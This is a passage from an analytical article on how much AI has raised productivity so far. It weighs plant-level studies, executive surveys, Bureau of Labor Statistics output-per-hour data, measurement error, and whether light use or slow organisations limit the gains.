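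A third method gave a fall of 44%, using as an instrument whether plant managers named a lack of AI expertise as an obstacle. Plants whose managers did not name it used only about 8% more AI. The method divides by that small difference, which magnifies any flaw in the comparison about twelvefold. McElheran and colleagues say the figure applies only to plants on the margin of adopting, about 3% of the sample. The estimate is better evidence that the early effect was negative than of its size.

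Plants that adopted AI built up more half-finished goods, as MacroMed had with its new machines, and bought more robots. Most of the loss was in plants at least 25 years old. These plants also dropped some practices that had made them efficient, such as reviewing performance figures with shop-floor staff and making sure everyone knew the production targets. The researchers estimate that dropping these practices accounts for about half of the older plants' loss. This suggests that adopting AI disrupted a working system of coordination before the plants had a replacement.

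From 2017 to 2021, early adopters' sales, employment and productivity grew faster than those of other manufacturers, which fits the J-curve. But those figures cover only businesses that survived until 2021, so they omit any that failed because of the disruption. Plants that did not use AI were more productive if other plants in the same company did. If the effect is real, it would help explain why large firms gain more, since a company with many plants can learn at one and apply the lessons at the others.

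The American and European results could both be right if some of the European firms were still in the early dip and others had passed it. None of these studies records the year each firm adopted AI, so they cannot separate the two groups. A firm considering AI today cannot tell from the 4% how long it would wait for a gain, or how much productivity it might lose first.

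## Executives' reports and national statistics: how much gain firms claim and how much shows

The European data behind the 4% estimate stop in 2024. Asking executives what AI has done for their firms is quicker. For *Firm Data on AI* (2026), Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues surveyed nearly 6,000 senior executives in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia between November 2025 and January 2026. Most were chief executives or finance directors. Respondents to the American and British surveys are unpaid, and staff check that they hold the jobs they claim. These precautions matter because impostors can make up most of the respondents in paid online surveys of executives.

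### Nine in ten see no effect

About 69% of firms used some form of AI, from 78% in the United States to 59% in Australia. Text generation was the most common of the many technologies counted, at 41% of firms, but the list also included robots and self-driving vehicles. In three of the four countries the researchers weighted the answers by employment, so the 69% is closer to the share of people who work at an AI-using firm than to the share of firms that use AI. The executives used AI for an average of 1.5 hours a week, and 28% never used it at work.

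In the March 2026 revision of a paper by Yotzov and colleagues, 89% of executives said AI had made no difference to their firms' sales per employee over the past three years, and more than 90% said the same about the number of people they employed. Some news reports gave the share as "over 80%", which comes from the abstract of the February version.

The average reported gain in productivity was 0.29% over three years, or about 0.1% a year. The 11% of firms that reported any effect therefore put it at about 2.6% on average. But the questionnaire offered only five answers, and the researchers counted "a small positive impact", meaning anything up to 5%, as 2.5%. An executive whose firm had gained 0.5% had to choose between "no impact" and an answer counted as 2.5%. Sales per employee can easily change by several per cent in a year for other reasons, so few executives would notice a gain of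 0.5%. The 89% that reported no effect are best read as firms where any effect was too small for executives to notice.

The same executives expected AI to have larger effects over the next three years, raising productivity by 1.4% and cutting employment by 0.7%, or about 1.75 million jobs in the four countries. American executives expected the largest productivity gain, 2.3%. Even so, 60% of all firms expected no effect on productivity. A separate survey of about 3,000 Americans found that employees expected AI to increase their employers' headcount by 0.5%.

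The researchers trust the forecasts because executives in these panels have predicted their firms' sales and staff numbers well. However, firms that expected ten points more sales growth than others grew only about five points faster. The average forecast could still be right, but nobody has a long record of forecasting the effects of AI.

The survey ran again in the summer of 2026, with nearly 9,000 executives in seven countries. They estimated that AI had raised productivity by 0.2% a year over the past three years and expected it to add 0.6% a year over the next three. They no longer expected a net loss of jobs. The new survey covered three more countries, so its 0.2% estimate is not directly comparable with the earlier 0.1%.

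### Two answers from the same finance executives

Baslandze, Edwards and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence, Productivity, and the Workforce*, asked 734 American finance executives a longer list of questions near the end of 2025. Executives gave the percentage change that AI had caused in revenue, in employment and in output per worker, among other things. This allows two estimates of the same gain. One is the executive's direct answer about output per worker. The other, which the researchers call implied productivity growth, is

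implied growth = growth in revenue due to AI − growth in employment due to AI

If AI brought in 2% more revenue and the firm needed 1% fewer people, implied productivity grew by 3%. The table shows the average answers, in percent, with the implied figure worked out from those averages. (The researchers calculate it firm by firm, so their own results differ slightly.)

| Firms and year | Revenue | Employment | Implied | Stated directly |
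|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500 or more staff, 2025 | +1.04 | −0.01 | +1.05 | +2.10 |
| Fewer than 500, 2025 | +0.54 | −0.01 | +0.55 | +1.67 |
| 500 or more staff, expected 2026 | +1.83 | −0.70 | +2.53 | +3.06 |
| Fewer than 500, expected 2026 | +1.82 | +0.08 | +1.74 | +2.97 |

Across all firms, executives said that AI had made their workers 1.8% more productive in 2025, but the gain implied by revenue and staff numbers was only about 0.6%.

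Both figures are hard to reconcile with what Yotzov and colleagues found. Their American executives reported a gain of between 0.24% and 0.29% over three years, while the finance executives reported at least twice as much for 2025 alone. The Federal Reserve Bank of Atlanta helped run both surveys at about the same time. The wording and the list of possible answers probably explain much of the difference, which is a reason to treat all of these numbers as rough.

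### Delay, quality, prices or optimism

Baslandze and colleagues think the gap between the two answers mostly reflects delay, because staff finish some tasks faster but still spend time learning and experimenting, so the revenue comes later. They note that the stated gain for 2025 is about the same as the implied gain executives expect for 2026, which would fit a delay of one year. But the 2026 figure is a forecast by the same executives who stated the 2025 gain. Their answers once 2026 is over will be a proper test. If implied growth is near 1.8%, the case for delay will be much stronger, and if it is 0.6% again, the executives were probably too hopeful.

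The second reading is that firms improve quality in ways the figures don't record. An insurer that answers claims in a day instead of a week, at the same premium, has improved its service without earning anything extra. This explanation overlaps with delayed gains, because customers who value the better service should eventually stay longer or pay more.

Falling prices could have the same effect. If every firm in an industry gets the same tool, competition may push them to pass the saving to customers. A firm that produces 3% more and cuts its prices by 2% has only about 1% more revenue. National statisticians, who adjust output for price changes, would still record the 3% gain.

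Optimism is harder to rule out than these other explanations. People misjudge AI's effect even on their own work, as the developers in METR's study did, and finance executives are judging other people's work. They may also have approved the spending on AI. The St. Louis Fed's *AI and Productivity* (2026) reports that firms increasingly mention AI when they discuss productivity with investors, although its effect is not clear in aggregate data. Managers on those calls have a reason to sound confident. The executives in the survey were answering less publicly, but they had no comparison group either, so even the 0.6% figure could be too high.

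Gains that are real for individual firms might also not add up across the economy, because some may come at other firms' expense. Implied gains in 2025 were about 0.8 points larger at firms that considered product development a very important reason to invest in AI, and also at firms that wanted to reach or serve customers better. Firms that mainly wanted to cut labour costs reported no clear extra gain. A shop that uses AI to write better advertisements may take its new customers from the shop next door, and its executive would honestly report a gain. Brynjolfsson proposed this kind of redistribution for computers in 1993.

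Baslandze and colleagues also estimate that only about 15% of the expected gain comes from extra capital per worker, compared with roughly half in the computer boom of the 1990s. Firms mostly rent AI by subscription and do not record it as an asset. The rest of the gain is not total factor productivity in the usual sense, because revenue, unlike value added, does not deduct the cost of subscriptions.

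### American output per hour since 2022

If firms across the country were gaining 1.8% a year from AI, national productivity should be growing noticeably faster, and it has grown faster. In the third quarter of 2026, output per hour in American business outside farming rose at an annual rate of 4.9%, or about 1.2% within the quarter, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Productivity and Costs* (8 December 2026). Over the year to that quarter, it rose 2.4%.

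| Period | Growth in output per hour, % a year |
|---|---|
| 1947 to third quarter of 2026 | 2.2 |
| End of 2007 to end of 2019 | 1.5 |
| End of 2019 to third quarter of 2026 | 2.3 |
| Start of 2023 to third quarter of 2025, early estimate | 2.7 |
| Year to third quarter of 2026 | 2.4 |

The 2.7% figure comes from Batten's *U.S. Productivity Jumped in Q3; Unit Labor Costs Fell*, which dates the acceleration to the beginning of 2023, about a month after ChatGPT's release. A Census Bureau survey cited by Yotzov and colleagues found that 5% of American businesses, employing 9% of the workforce, used AI in February 2024. If those firms had been responsible for the whole increase in productivity growth from 1.5% to 2.7%, they would have had to become about 13% more productive every year. Some employees were using chatbots without telling anyone, so the true share was higher, but this unreported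 use seems unlikely to explain the acceleration.

Productivity growth has barely risen further as AI has spread. It averaged 2.2% in 2025, according to the bureau's figures as reported in Used Car News' *Productivity Jumped in Q4*, and the latest yearly figure is only slightly higher.

In *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy*, Carollo, Crane and colleagues at the Federal Reserve Board (2026) likewise conclude that AI's effect on national productivity has been small so far and that the recent pickup probably reflects causes older than generative AI. They did most of the work in June, before the strong third quarter. They expect AI's effects to be large and lasting eventually, with most of the change still to come.

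On a more hopeful interpretation, the pickup could be the start of the rising part of Brynjolfsson's J-curve, in which unrecorded investment hides productivity gains at first and the gains show up later. However, the curve turns up only when unrecorded investment stops growing quickly, and American firms are still increasing their AI budgets. The Atlanta Fed (2026) estimates that spending will rise by half this year, to roughly $2,000 per employee. If the training and reorganising that go with it are growing as fast, the J-curve implies that official figures still understate productivity and that the returns are yet to come.

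### What one national number can hide

Economists can't observe how fast US productivity would have grown without AI, so they have to guess, and their estimates of AI's effect depend more on that guess than on measured growth. The latest growth rate of 2.4% looks like a revival compared with 1.5% a year, but it is ordinary compared with the average since 1947.

The effect economists are looking for is also smaller than the errors in the data. Executives in the summer survey thought AI was adding 0.2% a year. In November, BLS's *Nonfarm business productivity up 2.1 percent* gave the growth for the year to the third quarter. A month later the bureau revised it to 2.4%, a change larger than the whole effect the executives reported. In March 2026, BLS raised its estimate for the third quarter of 2025 to 5.2%, mainly because people had worked fewer hours than it had thought. Further revisions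 must have since lowered that figure below 4.9%, because the bureau called this year's third quarter the strongest since 2020.

Productivity can rise without any change in how people work. In the third quarter, output grew while hours did not change. Mutikani (2026), in *US third-quarter worker productivity revised sharply higher*, suggests that the productivity surge could explain why firms were hiring so few people. But slow hiring could also have raised productivity, since firms that are nervous about the future may put off hiring and stretch the staff they have, which raises output per hour for a while.

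The national average also depends on which industries are becoming more productive. Suppose 10 people in a technology industry each produce five units and 90 people elsewhere each produce one. If the ten become 10% more productive, total output rises from 140 to 145, or 3.6%, although the other 90 produce no more than before. Something like this may be happening. The St. Louis Fed's *Early signs of AI-driven productivity growth in the information sector* (2026) reports that productivity in that sector, which includes software and internet companies, has grown much faster than in the economy as a whole since generative AI arrived.

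Part of that lead could come from AI helping programmers, and part probably comes from strong sales of AI. When a bank subscribes to an AI service, the payment counts towards the information sector's value added before the bank has gained anything. During the computer boom, economists had the same trouble separating the gains of firms that made computers from the gains of firms that used them.

Total factor productivity would help with part of the problem, because it accounts for business investment in data centres. The bureau publishes it annually, not in its quarterly release, so there will be no official figure for 2026 until next year. Even then, the figure will not show what caused any rise.

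### Light use or slow organisations?

If firms are gaining little from AI, it may be because they hardly use it. Estimates of adoption vary widely because researchers count different things. TechInformed reported that in July, 56% of the businesses that use Ramp, a corporate payments company, paid for AI, while the Census Bureau, which asks whether a business has used AI in any of its functions, put adoption at 22%. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (Bonney, Breaux and colleagues, 2026) found that workers used AI in 23% of American firms, and that in 65% of those firms they used it for three tasks or fewer.

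Spending is just as uneven. The Next Web reports that the median firm in Ramp's data spends $11.38 per employee a month on AI, while the top 1% spend $7,500. The Atlanta Fed's average of $2,000 a year therefore describes a typical company poorly. Half of the large firms in the finance executives' survey planned to spend less than $258 per employee in 2026.

Light use limits how much AI can raise output. American employees told Yotzov's team that they used AI for about 1.8 hours a week. If it doubled their speed during those hours, they would do an extra 1.8 hours' worth of work, which is 4.5% of a 40-hour week. American workers report smaller time savings, of 1.4 to 2.2% of hours, which no firm could turn into a 20% rise in output.

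But light use cannot explain why a saving of about 2% turns into 0.6% of extra revenue per worker, or less. Unless workers overestimate what they save, some of the saved time must be going elsewhere. Queues are unlikely to be the cause at this level of use. For a reviewer who can finish 10 changes a day and receives eight, 2% more work from AI would raise the average time to clear review from four hours to about four hours and twenty minutes, which few people would notice. Small amounts of time are hard to use. A manager cannot cut a job because twenty people each have 45 minutes to spare, and that spare time does not make customers order more.

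The finance executives reported larger gains at firms that had invested in AI than at firms that had not, but among the investors, those that spent more gained only modestly more. If shallow use were the whole problem, the firms that spent more should have gained much more. However, Bonney and colleagues found that firms performed better when they had built AI into more of their work. This is weak evidence that broader use caused the better results, because well-run firms may be more likely to use AI broadly.

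Software is the only field where AI use is already heavy, and there the organisation seems to limit the gains. The firms Chen and Stratton studied produced more pull requests with coding agents but did not finish measurably more tasks. So light use is probably the better explanation for most firms today, and slow organisations for the few that use AI most.

The balance may shift soon. Chatterji, Holtz and colleagues (2026), in *How Organizations Use AI*, examined OpenAI's records of the version of ChatGPT that it sells to large organisations. The amount of text ChatGPT produced for them grew about sevenfold between June 2025 and March 2026. Half of that growth came from organisations that already had it in June 2025, which increased their use nearly fourfold, and the other half came from new customers.

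Text produced is a loose measure of work done, because a newer model may write longer answers to the same question. All five researchers work for OpenAI or did the study as paid contractors, and they had no data on other companies' products. They found that early-career staff sent the tool many more messages than senior colleagues did, and marketing staff sent more than executives. In most firms, junior people write drafts and senior people approve them. If junior staff remain the heavier users as use grows, AI will speed up writing more than approving, and approval may become a bottleneck in offices, as it already has at software companies.

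### What firms are doing next

In *AI's anti-change agents* (Peck, 2026), several executives describe being stuck between these two stages. At a private dinner for heads of human resources, one described inheriting a $10 million AI bill with no clear account of what the money had bought. Others thought they would have to redesign entire workflows to benefit from AI. Brian Elliott, an executive in residence at the consulting firm that hosted the dinner, said that individuals at almost every company had reported gains that did not appear in the results of the company, or even of a department.

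Boards are losing patience. Jeff Christian, who runs a recruiting firm, told Peck that some companies were replacing 20 to 30% of their senior executives because those executives could not lead the change. Christian earns money when companies replace executives, and consultants earn money when companies redesign their work, so both have reasons to blame the organisation. Anthropic does too, since a supplier would rather blame its customers than its product. Its filing to sell shares to the public lists "the natural resistance to change within organizations" as an obstacle to its growth.

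Peck also reports that Torsten Slok, chief economist at the investment firm Apollo, found flat revenue per worker and profit margins at S&P 500 companies outside the seven largest technology firms. Officially measured output per hour at American companies outside finance rose by 5.0% in the year to the third quarter. Both could be right if the technology firms account for most of the rise. The measures also differ, because the S&P companies count sales and staff abroad and the official figures adjust for prices. Slok adds that companies outside technology are pulling back from AI. That is hard to reconcile with the Atlanta Fed's forecast of a 50% rise in spending, unless a few heavy spenders account for the increase.

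Some firms are holding back because of security and liability risks. Rob Hornby, who jointly runs the consultancy AlixPartners, told Peck that banks were worried about hacks, and about who would pay if an AI agent used a customer's account to buy something the customer did not want. Companies that think they might be liable are stopping the work altogether. Finance executives whose firms had not invested in AI cited untrained staff, privacy and doubts about the technology itself among their main reasons. In cases like these, organisational limits cause the light use, because staff cannot use a tool heavily until somebody with the authority to accept the risk has approved it.
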